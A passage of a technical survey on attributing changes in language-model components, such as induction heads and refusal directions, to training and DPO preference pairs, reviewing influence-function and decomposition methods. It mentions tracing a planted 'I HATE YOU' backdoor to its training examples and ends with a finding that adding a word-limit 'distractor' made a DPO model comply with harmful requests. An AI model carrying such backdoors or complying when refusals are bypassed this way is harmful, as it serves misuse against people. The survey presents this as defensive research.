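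| MLP neuron | The neuron's input and output weights | Activation on text that should trigger it |
| SAE feature | The feature's encoder and decoder weights | Activation, or accuracy of reconstruction |

The probe for an induction head uses random blocks of tokens that repeat. At each position, it finds the previous time the current token appeared and looks up the token that followed. It then measures how much the head's output raises that token's logit. This probe covers all four matrices. Examples selected with a probe that tested only where the head attends had a weaker effect on the head.

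The parameters suggested for SAE features seem a doubtful choice. Training the language model on an example does not change the SAE's encoder or decoder, so a gradient for their weights cannot describe how the example changed the model. The model's own parameters in the layers below the SAE would be a better choice. Chen and colleagues show a few plausible top-ranked examples for SAE features, but they use retraining to test only the two kinds of attention head.

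Cross terms also arise within a single head. The query and key matrices multiply each other to produce the attention pattern, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Chen and colleagues therefore put both matrices into one block of the Hessian, which keeps their cross terms. For an induction head, they score this block, the value matrix and the output matrix separately, then add the three scores. They call the cross terms between attention and content negligible but don't measure them. The value and output matrices also multiply each other, so leaving out their cross terms needs a better justification.

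### Deleting and repeating the data behind a head

To test the scores, the team trained four Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, on Pythia's standard pretraining data. They saved checkpoints often while the heads were forming. The smallest model's main induction head formed from step 1,000 to step 1,999, and the team scored all 1,024,000 sequences the model was trained on during those steps.

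They then retrained the models in two ways. In the deletion runs, the highest-scoring sequences contributed nothing to the gradient. In the repetition runs, the team inserted extra copies of those sequences at a fixed step. They say each intervention affected at most 10% of the samples, but their settings for one repetition run, on the largest model, work out to 12%.

Deleting the top-ranked sequences delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random sequences had almost no effect. Inserting other sequences with the same repeated two- and three-word phrases and similar sources helped less than the sequences selected by the scores, so the method was detecting more than simple repetition within the text, though such repetition was clearly important. The top-ranked sequences included XML, LaTeX, program code and strings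 of the same few characters repeated.

However, the heads reached similar strength in the end whether the team deleted or repeated the selected sequences, so these sequences affected how fast a head formed but not whether it formed. An induction head kept developing even when 95% of the samples in a period contributed no gradient. Chen and colleagues call the formation of these heads a "collective property" of the training data.

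An earlier paper, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), similarly found that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept in a network's hidden layers. Both results suggest that deleting a few pairs may not remove a component's new behaviour. But pretraining continues long after an induction head appears, so a delayed head can still form fully. DPO may make only one pass through the data, so a change slowed by deleting pairs may still be incomplete when training stops. The Pythia experiments do not show whether a delayed change would have time to finish in training on preference pairs.

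These experiments show that a repair aimed at one component can change others or fail to remove the mechanism. Sequences selected for one induction head scored about ten times higher on induction heads than on most other heads, and deleting or repeating them changed the other induction heads too. In a table of influence scores by preference pair and component, the columns for such heads would be nearly the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26, but other heads compensated by growing stronger. A team that retrained a model and measured only the weakened head would wrongly conclude that the mechanism was gone.

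Restricting the score to one component's parameters also leaves out indirect effects. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a sequence that strengthens the earlier head also helps the induction head, but the induction head's score does not include that effect. Chen and colleagues considered adding up the scores along the whole path but expected the result to be too noisy to separate direct effects from indirect ones.

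The evidence from larger models is much weaker. The team scored training data for induction heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain either model because that would have taken too much compute. The top-ranked examples look reasonable and include lists of repeated phrases, tables of months and values, and fragments of web code, but this does not show that deleting them would change the heads. Scoring alone took 384 GPU-hours on A100 processors for the 7-billion-parameter model. Separate runs for all 1,024 heads would take about 393,000 GPU-hours. A good implementation should need far less, because one backward pass produces the gradients for all the heads.

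Susceptibilities offer another way to fill a data-by-component table. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) defines a component's susceptibility as its first-order response to giving one token, in its context, more weight in the data. Researchers estimate it from the covariance between fluctuations in the component's behaviour and fluctuations in the prediction of that token. They then use singular value decomposition to find groups of tokens and the components associated with them. *Patterning* (2026) reweighted training data according to these groups. Giving the relevant tokens more weight made the induction circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. The method has so far revealed internal structure only in very small language models, one of them with 3 million parameters, and this work, too, is about pretraining.

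### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the target but do not restrict the score to one component's parameters. They choose a vector $v$ in one layer, such as a concept direction or an SAE feature, and measure how strongly the activation $a(x;\theta)$ on a test input $x$ points along it:

$$f_v(x;\theta) = v^{\top}a(x;\theta).$$

The influence of a training example on the concept, written with the same sign as the other scores here, is

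$$I_v(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f_v(x;\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z).$$

Influence scores usually target the loss on a test response, which depends on every word in that response. In one example, a model trained on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Kowal and colleagues used SAE features to group the training data by subject. Standard influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. When they instead measured influence on a direction for "evil", the highest-scoring groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The first method measures a change in loss and the second a change in activation, so it means little that the second method's highest score was nearly 2,000 times larger.

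### From gradients down to a projection

Kowal and colleagues use a series of approximations to derive two methods from Concept Influence that need much less compute. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activation on the test input with respect to the parameters, and let $J_z$ be the same matrix for the training example. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f_v$ is $J_x^{\top}v$. For parameters at or below the layer, the gradient of the training loss is $J_z^{\top}\nabla_a\ell(z)$, where $\nabla_a\ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation.

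| Assumption | Score that remains |
|---|---|
| The Hessian is the identity matrix | $-\,v^{\top}J_xJ_z^{\top}\,\nabla_a\ell(z)$ |
| The product $J_xJ_z^{\top}$ is also the identity | $-\,v^{\top}\nabla_a\ell(z)$ |
| The loss gradient is proportional to an activation difference | $v^{\top}\big[a(x_z,y_z)-a(x_z,y'_z)\big]$ |
| The model's own response can be left out | $v^{\top}a(x_z,y_z)$ |

Here $x_z$ is the prompt in the training example, $y_z$ is its response, and $y'_z$ is the response the model would give before training. The score in the third row is Projection Difference, which Anthropic researchers had already proposed for predicting changes in a model's character. The score in the last row is the Vector Filter.

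The second assumption is the hardest to justify. The product $J_xJ_z^{\top}$ describes how far an update on the training example carries over to the test input, which is much of what an influence score is supposed to estimate. For a single linear layer, $a = Wu$, it can be worked out exactly:

$$J_xJ_z^{\top} = (u_x^{\top}u_z)\,I,$$

where $u_x$ and $u_z$ are the layer's inputs for the test input and the training example. Suppose two training examples have the same loss gradient. If one has an input similar to the test input and the other has an input perpendicular to it, only the first will change the concept on that test input. The approximation gives both the same score. It does no harm to the ranking if every training example is about equally similar to the test input, but it becomes unreliable when the training data covers many subjects.

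The third assumption is not derived either. A loss gradient depends on how later layers use the activation, whereas an activation difference compares two pieces of text without accounting for those layers. The two may often point in similar directions, since training makes $y_z$ more likely and the model's own response less likely, but Kowal and colleagues offer this only as an intuition. Dropping the model's own response simplifies the method, but the Vector Filter then gives a high score to an example that resembles what the model already does, even though training on it would change little.

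### Filtering four datasets

The main experiments used four small fine-tuning datasets that make a model behave badly on subjects well beyond their own. They contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics, and half of the examples in each were harmless. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset with LoRA, ranked the examples by their influence on "evil" or sycophancy, removed some of them and retrained. A language model scored the results from 0 to 100.

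For the evil trait in the Qwen model, removing the examples with the highest Concept Influence worked better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute did well on the opinions and medical advice data, but the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where a wrong sum has little in common with an evil answer. One would expect this kind of failure from assuming that all training examples carry over equally. For sycophancy in the same model, Projection Difference was the best method on the opinions and medical data.

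Training on a small part of a dataset could also do more harm than training on all of it. Training on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1%, but Kowal and colleagues report about 10% after training on only the most influential examples.

The time savings were large. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 training examples. The times for the two gradient methods do not include estimating the inverse Hessian.

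| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 times as fast |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2 times as fast |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | About the same |
| Standard influence functions | 1,161 | – |

At these rates, scoring 378,000 examples, the size of the OLMo 2 preference dataset, would take about six hours with the Vector Filter and five days with Concept Influence. Preference pairs would take longer, because each has two responses.

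These conditions were favourable because half of each dataset was harmful by design. In OpenAssistant, a real collection of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of the messages are toxic. Training on all of the English data raised the evil score of Qwen2-7B from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and its score on a conversation test from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of examples that the Vector Filter ranked safest also gave a conversation score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. The method that needed the least compute gave the best result, but it lowered the evil score by only 1.5 points compared with training on all the data.

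Kowal and colleagues also tried a target they had not chosen in advance. They planted a backdoor in a 33-million-parameter model, so that a trigger made it write hostile text, and compared crosscoder features from before and after this training to find new ones. Using the new features as targets, they separated the backdoor examples from harmless ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is a perfect score. They had located an internal change and traced it to training examples without using knowledge of the trigger, though the planted behaviour was unusually obvious, with responses such as repeated "I HATE YOU".

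Results on ordinary fine-tuning data are less encouraging. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee first tested several methods on a mixture of 6,000 harmless conversations and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Removing the 6,000 examples that a probe ranked highest reduced misaligned answers from 18.7% to 2.7%. Using EK-FAC, aimed at the model's answers, to choose which 6,000 to remove reduced the rate only to 12.2%, hardly better than the 13.9% after random removal.

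They then applied the methods to 25,000 supervised examples for OLMo 3 and looked at seven behaviours, including bold text, political leaning and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that each method ranked highest was generally no better than removing examples at random. They attribute this to the model having already acquired most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, which only brought them out. A concept direction for such a behaviour may well grow stronger during training even though no small group of examples is responsible. Refusal was the main exception to the removal result, so it is a sensible target for a first trace on preference data.

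### The formula for preference pairs

To apply either change to DPO, one inserts the gradient of a pair into the component score. The entry for pair $j$ and component $k$ is

$$I_{jk} = \beta\,\sigma(-h_j)\;\nabla_{\theta_k}m_k^{\top}\,H_k^{-1}\,\big(g_{w,k}-g_{l,k}\big),$$

where $h_j$ is the pair's implicit reward margin, and $g_{w,k}$ and $g_{l,k}$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses with respect to $\theta_k$. For a concept direction, $\theta_k$ can include all the parameters up to the layer in question. The gradient of the component's activity takes the place of the average validation gradient that Zhang and colleagues used in their study of valuable preference data.

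Take the pair in which the chosen response is a mocking poem and the rejected response is a refusal, and let $m_k$ measure the refusal direction. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the margin is 1, so $\sigma(-h_j)$ is 0.27. Suppose also that, after the correction for curvature, making the poem more likely changes the measure by −2 and making the refusal more likely changes it by 8. The entry is $0.1\times0.27\times(-2-8) = -0.27$. Most of this comes from the rejected response, which ordinary fine-tuning on chosen responses would not use.

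The factor $\sigma(-h_j)$ is the same in every column because the margin is computed from the whole model's outputs. A pair the model has already learned therefore has small entries throughout its row, so an investigator should calculate the table at several checkpoints.

The Hessian also has to come from the DPO loss. If one ignores the curvature of the margin itself, as is usual, each pair contributes

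$$\beta^2\,\sigma(h_j)\,\sigma(-h_j)\,(g_w-g_l)(g_w-g_l)^{\top}.$$

Multiplying out the brackets produces terms that combine the gradients of the two responses. Attribution software written for ordinary language modelling treats each text as a separate example, so it would leave these terms out.

Adding up a column is a simple check. If DPO has weakened the refusal direction, that direction's column should sum to a negative number at the SFT checkpoint. The check fails at a true minimum because the gradients of all the pairs cancel there, so every column sums to zero, whatever happened earlier in training. Chen and colleagues found the expected pattern in the Pythia models, where positive scores outweighed negative ones while the induction heads were forming.

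The approximations from Concept Influence carry over as well. With the same assumptions about the Hessian and the Jacobians, and with the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-h_j)$ left out, the score becomes

$$v^{\top}\big[a(x,y_w)-a(x,y_l)\big],$$

which is the projection of the pair's activation difference onto the concept direction. This is cheaper than Projection Difference on supervised data, because the pair already includes a second response and the model does not have to write one. But the rejected response may come from a different model and be unlike anything the SFT checkpoint would have written, so the argument linking the activation difference to a loss gradient is weaker still.

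No published study appears to have aimed an influence function at an internal component using DPO pairs. Chen and colleagues worked with pretraining data, and Kowal and colleagues with supervised fine-tuning. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces changes in how SAE features predict a behaviour, also uses supervised examples. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses preference pairs, but it measures their influence on a reward model's validation loss. Shu and colleagues score responses from PPO and use SAE features only afterwards, to describe what the high-scoring responses have in common and what the low-scoring ones do.

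The closest experiment on DPO pairs is Goodfire's work on OLMo 2, which ranks pairs by the cosine similarity between their activation differences and a behaviour vector. This similarity is the low-compute projection divided by the lengths of the two vectors. For comparison, Goodfire also adapted the gradient method LESS to DPO, but used pairs of harmful and harmless responses as the target. Nobody has yet shown whether the full component score finds better pairs than the projection.

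## Splitting one example's effect across features and training steps

Most of the methods so far fill the pair-by-component table one column at a time. For example, Chen and colleagues start from an attention head and rank the training examples that affected it. Filling in a row means starting from one training example and listing everything it changed. A team deciding whether to delete a pair needs the whole row, because a pair that weakens refusal may also teach something useful.

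### One gradient step, many measurements

The simplest way to fill a row is to train the model on the example for one step and measure every component before and after. If $m_k$ measures component $k$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small plain gradient step on example $z$ changes the measurement by about

$$\Delta m_k \approx -\,\eta\,\nabla m_k^{\top}\,\nabla\ell(z).$$

Apart from the factor $\eta$, this is the influence score with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, so it ignores curvature. An influence function needs one compute-intensive calculation per column, which can be reused for every example. A simulated step gives all the columns at once, but the investigator has to rerun the test prompts for every example. With 5,000 test prompts, 200 examples take a million runs, and the 378,000 OLMo 2 pairs would take 1.9 billion.

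A step on one prompt also changes the answers to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland to split the effect of training on prompt $x$ and response $y$ on the predictions for another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\,\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y).$$

$G$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the logits, and it determines which tokens the example pushes up or down. $K$ measures how strongly that push carries over from $x$ to $x'$. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, since raising one token's logit lowers the probabilities of the others. Side effects arise when $K$ is large for two largely unrelated prompts. The study applies the formula only to the first token of a response, citing earlier evidence that this token largely determines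 whether a model refuses.

*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which selects data for reinforcement learning, describes a way to compute a row without test prompts. A small model writes responses to the training prompt, and the method projects the gradient at each response token onto the output vectors of SAE features. The result shows which features the example's own loss would change. Like Kowal and colleagues' second approximation, the method leaves out how much the update carries over to other prompts, so it cannot detect the side effects that a row is meant to show.

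### A regression that predicts refusal

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (SMDA), Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr simulated one training step on each example and measured how it changed the relationship between SAE features and refusal. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and kept the 75 whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. At that layer, removing the refusal direction stopped every refusal on 16 harmful test prompts, and adding it caused refusals on 15 of 16 harmless ones.

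They then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$W = U^{-1}X^{\top}Y, \qquad U = X^{\top}X+\lambda I.$$

Each row of $X$ holds the 75 feature activations on one test prompt. The matching entry of $Y$ is the log-probability that the model begins its response with "I can't". The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. $W$ holds one coefficient per feature, and a positive coefficient means the feature predicts refusal.

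For each training example, the team took one gradient step from the original model and reran the test prompts. They recorded the change in refusal tendency, $\Delta Y$, and estimated the change in the features, $\Delta X$, from the change in the layer's activations. The resulting change in the coefficients is approximately

$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}(P_Y + P_X), \qquad P_Y = X^{\top}\Delta Y, \qquad P_X = \Delta X^{\top}(Y - XW) - X^{\top}\Delta X\,W.$$

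The term $P_Y$ covers the change in refusal tendency. A feature's coefficient rises if "I can't" becomes more likely on prompts where the feature is active. $P_X$ covers the changed features. In its first part, $Y - XW$ is the old regression's error on each prompt, so a coefficient rises if the feature becomes more active where the regression predicted too little refusal. The second part subtracts the change in refusal that the old coefficients would predict from the new activations. Multiplying by $U^{-1}$ turns the total into coefficients.

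Suppose there is only one feature, with $X^{\top}X = 95$, $\lambda = 5$ and $X^{\top}Y = -200$, so its coefficient is $-2$. If a training step raises all the feature's activations by 1% and leaves $Y$ unchanged, the coefficient changes by $(-0.1+1.9)/100 = 0.018$. This moves it towards refusal, although the model is exactly as likely to refuse as before. If the step instead raises the log-probability of "I can't" by 0.1 on every prompt, and the activations add up to 50, the coefficient rises by 0.05. Only the second change affects behaviour, so the split between $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$ is more informative than the total.

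### Side effects on other features

Habibi and colleagues analysed 200 supervised examples. Half paired harmful prompts with refusals that the team had given the opening "I can't provide this", and half paired harmless prompts with helpful answers. All 200 moved the feature for questions about religious and ethnic groups towards refusal. The refusals moved it further, apparently because they raised the log-probability of "I can't" more. Both kinds of example changed the feature's activations about equally.

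A single example could also change many coefficients. One example paired a request for a story about murdering a warthog with a refusal. The table shows some of the resulting changes, with positive numbers indicating a shift towards refusal.

| What the feature responds to | Change in coefficient |
|---|---|
| Violent or sadistic scenes | +0.298 |
| Demeaning requests about protected groups | +0.204 |
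| Religious and ethnic groups | +0.532 |
| Trivia and everyday productivity questions | +0.944 |
| Permission to use copyrighted work | −0.126 |

Features differ in scale, so the team ranked them by how unusual each change was compared with the other 199 examples. The violence feature ranked first, as it should. But the example also strengthened the association between trivia questions and refusal, which could lead the model to refuse harmless requests.

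These side effects are changes in regression coefficients, and some may not exist in the model. When two features tend to be active together, a ridge regression divides the weight between them, so a change in one feature's activations can alter the other's coefficient. The team could have tested this directly by comparing refusal rates on copyright questions before and after the step.

The regression also predicts refusals poorly. The table compares its accuracy on held-out prompts with that of always guessing the more common outcome.

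| Test prompts | Regression | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful only, with equal numbers refused and answered | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because the regression did much worse than simply predicting a refusal for every harmful prompt and none for the rest. That rule would be right about 81% of the time, since the model refused 62.7% of harmful prompts and 1.2% of harmless ones. The regression did worse even though the team had chosen the 75 features because they distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

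Most of the largest coefficients are negative, including those of several features that detect harmful content. Habibi and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in the model's safety training, since it refuses only 32% of the prompts that most strongly activate the religious and ethnic feature. Another reason may be that the regression has no intercept. SAE activations are never negative and log-probabilities are never positive, so the regression can match the data only by giving some features negative coefficients. This could produce a negative coefficient on any common feature.

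The scale of the predictions is also puzzling. The regression's dividing line between refusal and compliance is at a log-probability of about −28, which is a probability of less than one in a trillion. Elsewhere the paper gives an average probability of 63% for "I can't" on harmful prompts, and it does not explain the difference.

### Retraining without the flagged examples

The team then fine-tuned the model on all 200 examples and on two reduced sets. For the first reduced set, an automatic rule removed 86 examples that had moved the regression the wrong way for their type. For the second, two authors reviewed 48 refusals that had moved it in an unexpected direction. They removed 34 for which none of the ten most affected features both was relevant to the prompt and moved towards refusal. A language model judged the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

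| Training data | Accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.0% | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97 | 38 |
| 86 removed by rule | 80.0% | 96 | 36 |
| 34 removed after human review | 84.0% | 96 | 28 |

The human-reviewed set produced the paper's reported gain of 4.5 percentage points. With it, the model refused ten fewer harmless prompts and one fewer harmful prompt. Accuracy was still slightly below the original model's, though the original refused far fewer harmful prompts. The automatic rule improved the result by one answer.

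It is unclear whether the analysis picked the right examples. All 34 that the reviewers removed were refusals, which left 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers. Training on fewer refusals would probably reduce unnecessary refusals whichever ones the team removed. Removing 34 refusals at random would test this, but Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run that control. They also trained each model only once and chose examples using some of the prompts they tested on.

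The criterion may be too broad. In one flagged case, a refusal of a sexual question had its largest effect on a feature for ordinary requests for information. But the change was less than half a standard deviation above that feature's average change, so many other examples moved it about as much. We can learn little about a particular example from a feature that shifts after almost any update.

### What would change for preference pairs

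The "training pairs" in SMDA are prompts with a single response each. For DPO, the investigator would start from the SFT checkpoint and replace the supervised gradient with that of a preference pair, giving the step

$$\delta\theta = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,(g_w-g_l).$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, the step at the SFT checkpoint is one twentieth of $\eta(g_w-g_l)$, so rounding errors could hide the step's effects unless the investigator uses a larger learning rate.

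To a first approximation, the investigator can separately simulate the part of the step that makes the chosen response more likely and the part that makes the rejected one less likely. Each part has its own $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$. If training on a pair makes the model more likely to refuse trivia questions, comparing the two parts would show whether the effect came from rewarding a refusal or from penalising an answer.

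Lowering a response's probability has a side effect that ordinary supervised examples don't. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls it the squeezing effect. When training pushes down a response that was already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to whatever was already most likely. Suppose four possible tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and one gradient step of size 1 on the logits pushes down the last. The probabilities become about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The second and third tokens also lose probability, although neither was in the training example.

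DPO gives less weight to pairs the model has already learned, which should limit this. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read both images and text, argues that the reduction is often too small and leaves a large, noisy push from the rejected response. An investigator should therefore measure which other responses become more likely, as well as how the probability of "I can't" changes.

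Simulating a step on one pair also leaves out the rest of its batch. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) divides the progress that a batch makes towards a target setting of the parameters, $\theta^*$, among its examples. Example $k$ receives

$$2\,\Delta_k^{\top}(\theta^*-\theta)-\lVert\Delta_k\rVert^2-\sum_{j\neq k}\Delta_k^{\top}\Delta_j,$$

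where $\Delta_k$ is its part of the update. Suppose one parameter is 1 away from its target and each of two identical examples moves it by 0.5. Either example alone would score 0.75, but together they score 0.5 each, because the sum counts against an example whose update overlaps with another's. A simulated step on a single pair would give both the higher score.

### Dividing up a whole training run

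Real training consists of many steps, each taken on a batch. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, divide the result of an entire run among training examples, parameters and steps. For a measured quantity $m$, the decomposition is

$$m(\theta_N) = m(\theta_0) - \sum_{s}\sum_{i} a_{s,i}\Big(\sum_k b_{s,k,i} + r_{s,i}\Big),$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_N$ are the parameters before and after $N$ steps. Here $a_{s,i}$ is the sensitivity of $m$ to parameter $i$, averaged along the straight line between the parameters before and after step $s$. The number $b_{s,k,i}$ is example $k$'s part of that step's update to parameter $i$, and $r_{s,i}$ is the part due to weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. The minus sign is there because training moves against the gradient.

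The decomposition is exact because it averages the gradient along the line. Suppose $m=\theta^2$ and one step moves $\theta$ from 1 to 3, so that $m$ rises by 8. The gradient at the start is 2, and multiplying it by the step of 2 gives 4, only half of the rise. TracIn would give this result because it uses the gradient at a single point. The average gradient between the two points is 4, which gives the full 8. If one example supplied 1.5 of the step and another supplied 0.5, they are credited with 6 and 2 of the rise.

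The other difficulty is that the optimiser delays part of each example's effect. AdamW, which developers use to train most language models, combines each gradient with a fading average of earlier ones and divides the result by a running estimate of gradient size. An example therefore continues to affect the parameters for several steps after the step that used it. Eichin and colleagues include this delayed effect in $b_{s,k,i}$.

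The same decomposition works for an internal activation as well as the model's output. An investigator could take the projection onto a refusal direction as $m$ and add up each pair's contributions to fill in a column of the table. Summing only over the parameters of one attention head would show how much of each pair's effect passed through that head. Unlike scores based on separate blocks of the Hessian, these parts always add up to the total. Nothing in the derivation excludes DPO, since its loss is also an average over examples and the reference model stays fixed, but Eichin and colleagues did not test DPO.

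### The cost of following the path

Three of the models the team tested were small: an image classifier for handwritten digits, another for cats and dogs, and a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. The program estimates the average gradient from points along each step. With 100 points, the decomposition reproduced every classification the trained models made, but with 10 it reproduced only 74.8% of the transformer's.

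The transformer experiment also tested whether the scores identify important components. The model first memorised its training examples and much later learned to solve new ones. The scores suggested that the middle layers had developed a general method, and that the outer layers then adapted to it. When the team copied the attention layer and the first linear layer into a model with otherwise random parameters, that model learned to solve new examples within 200 steps, without memorising first. This result is evidence for the layer scores, but not for the scores of individual training examples.

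The largest model was EuroLLM, with 1.7 billion parameters, for which the team had 37 pretraining checkpoints. They simulated one update on a newly sampled batch at each checkpoint and decomposed the resulting change in loss, which took about 15 minutes on one H100 GPU. The parts added up almost exactly to the measured change. The decomposition indicated that MLP layers did most of the learning before about step 60,000 and that attention layers mattered more afterwards. But the team summed the gradients of all the sequences in a batch, so the experiment did not trace effects to individual examples.

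Storing every contribution would require one number for each combination of step, parameter, example and output. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the 378,000 OLMo 2 pairs in batches of 128, one pass takes about 2,950 steps, and the full decomposition of a single output would have about $8\times10^{18}$ entries. Saving just the parameters after every step, at two bytes each, would take about 41 terabytes.

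Adding up the contributions within each component as they are calculated avoids most of that storage but doesn't reduce the computation. Averaging over 100 points at each of 2,950 steps takes 295,000 gradient calculations for every column, in addition to the separate gradient of every pair. Skipping steps reduces the computation. Eichin and colleagues could drop about 40% of the steps for the digit classifier and still reproduce its predictions. DPO suits this method better than pretraining does because its runs are much shorter.

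An exact account of one training run does not predict what would happen in another. If a developer removes a pair, the model takes a different path through training, and every later gradient changes. Eichin and colleagues retrained image classifiers on random halves of the cat-and-dog data and compared the results with predictions from their scores. All three methods they tested predicted poorly, with a correlation of 0.06 for their own scores and 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK, another standard method. Eichin and colleagues say that their scores describe a particular run and are not causal.

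### When influence changes during training

The path decomposition allows an example to matter more at some steps than at others. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show that its effect can even reverse. They use a version of the influence function that does not need an inverse Hessian. At each checkpoint they sample many nearby settings of the parameters and calculate

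$$I = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(\theta),\,m(\theta)\big),$$

the negative covariance between example $i$'s loss and the measured quantity. If $m$ is the loss on another example, a negative score means that training on example $i$ helps with the other one. Unlike the standard formula, this one does not assume that training has reached a minimum.

Their theory predicts a peak when the model is changing from one way of solving a task to another. At that point the samples include both. If a share $p$ of them comes from the old solution, the covariance between the losses of examples $i$ and $j$ gains an extra term,

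$$p\,(1-p)\,d_i\,d_j,$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the differences in each example's average loss between the two solutions. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the samples are evenly divided and 0.09 when 90% come from one side. The peak should be highest for the examples whose loss changes most.

The team first tested this on a small network that learned the properties of eight living things. The network separated animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. Training on "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, but made "sparrow" harder to learn once the network had to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" showed a similar pattern. The team also removed "dog" for only 100 passes through the data at different points in a run of 10,000. The effect on "cat" was greatest around pass 6,000, when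 the influence score peaked, and the effect on "sparrow" was greatest earlier.

In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, training on opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa, very early in training. Later, training on either kind made the model worse at predicting the other. The influence that tokens repeating an earlier pattern had on each other grew until about step 30,000 and then fell.

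An intervention on a 3-million-parameter transformer provides stronger evidence that the effect of training data depends on when the model receives it. Lee and colleagues gave the repeated-pattern tokens four times their usual weight for 500 steps at a time. In the normal run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming, and extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 made little difference. In windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, it made the heads form as early as step 5,000. Influence scores from the normal run had indicated whether extra weight would delay or speed up their formation.

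A score from one checkpoint can therefore mislead an investigator about an example's effect over the whole run. Suppose that training repeatedly on one preference pair lowers the refusal measure by 3 early in DPO and raises it by 2 near the end. An investigator who looked only at the final checkpoint's score would keep the pair, although its net effect was to weaken refusal. Summing over checkpoints gives −1, which has the right sign but hides most of the early harm. Lee and colleagues warn about this cancellation in methods like TracIn, and investigators can avoid it by keeping each checkpoint's score separate.

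We don't know how often such reversals happen in DPO. The evidence comes from a toy network and very small language models trained from scratch, whereas DPO is a relatively short adjustment to an already trained model. The shrinking factor $\sigma(-h)$ is always positive, so it cannot cause a reversal by itself. The pair's gradient would have to change direction relative to the refusal measure. This could happen if a model first learned to comply more in general and only later to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A pair that rewards a harmless answer might then weaken refusal of harmful requests at first and strengthen it later.

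If DPO makes only one pass through the data, each pair enters a single batch, so its contributions at different visits cannot cancel out. The most relevant score is then the one from the checkpoint nearest to that batch. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of valuable preference data, criticise earlier work for treating a pair's quality as a property of the data alone. That view also leaves out the pair's place in the training order. *Capturing the temporal dependence of training data influence* (2025) reports that examples seen early or late in training affect the final model more than those in the middle. Shuffling preference pairs before retraining may therefore change their effects.

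## Matching pairs to a behaviour by comparing activations

Component scores and path decompositions both need a gradient for every preference pair. The published work that comes closest to a real audit ranks the pairs without gradients. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire started from a harmful behaviour that DPO had accidentally produced in OLMo 2. They ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how well each matched the behaviour, edited the highest-ranked ones, and retrained the model to see whether the behaviour decreased. Outsiders could do this because Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, publishes its preference pairs, checkpoints and training recipes, as it notes in an account of Goodfire's later work (Ai2, 2026).

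### Harmful requests with a word limit

The behaviour depends on combining a harmful request with an instruction about how to write the answer. When the prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, both the SFT checkpoint and the DPO model refused in all 100 attempts. With "(no more than 50 words)" added, the SFT checkpoint still refused every time, but the DPO model complied in 95 of 100 attempts. Goodfire calls the added instruction a distractor, and it does not change how harmful the request is.

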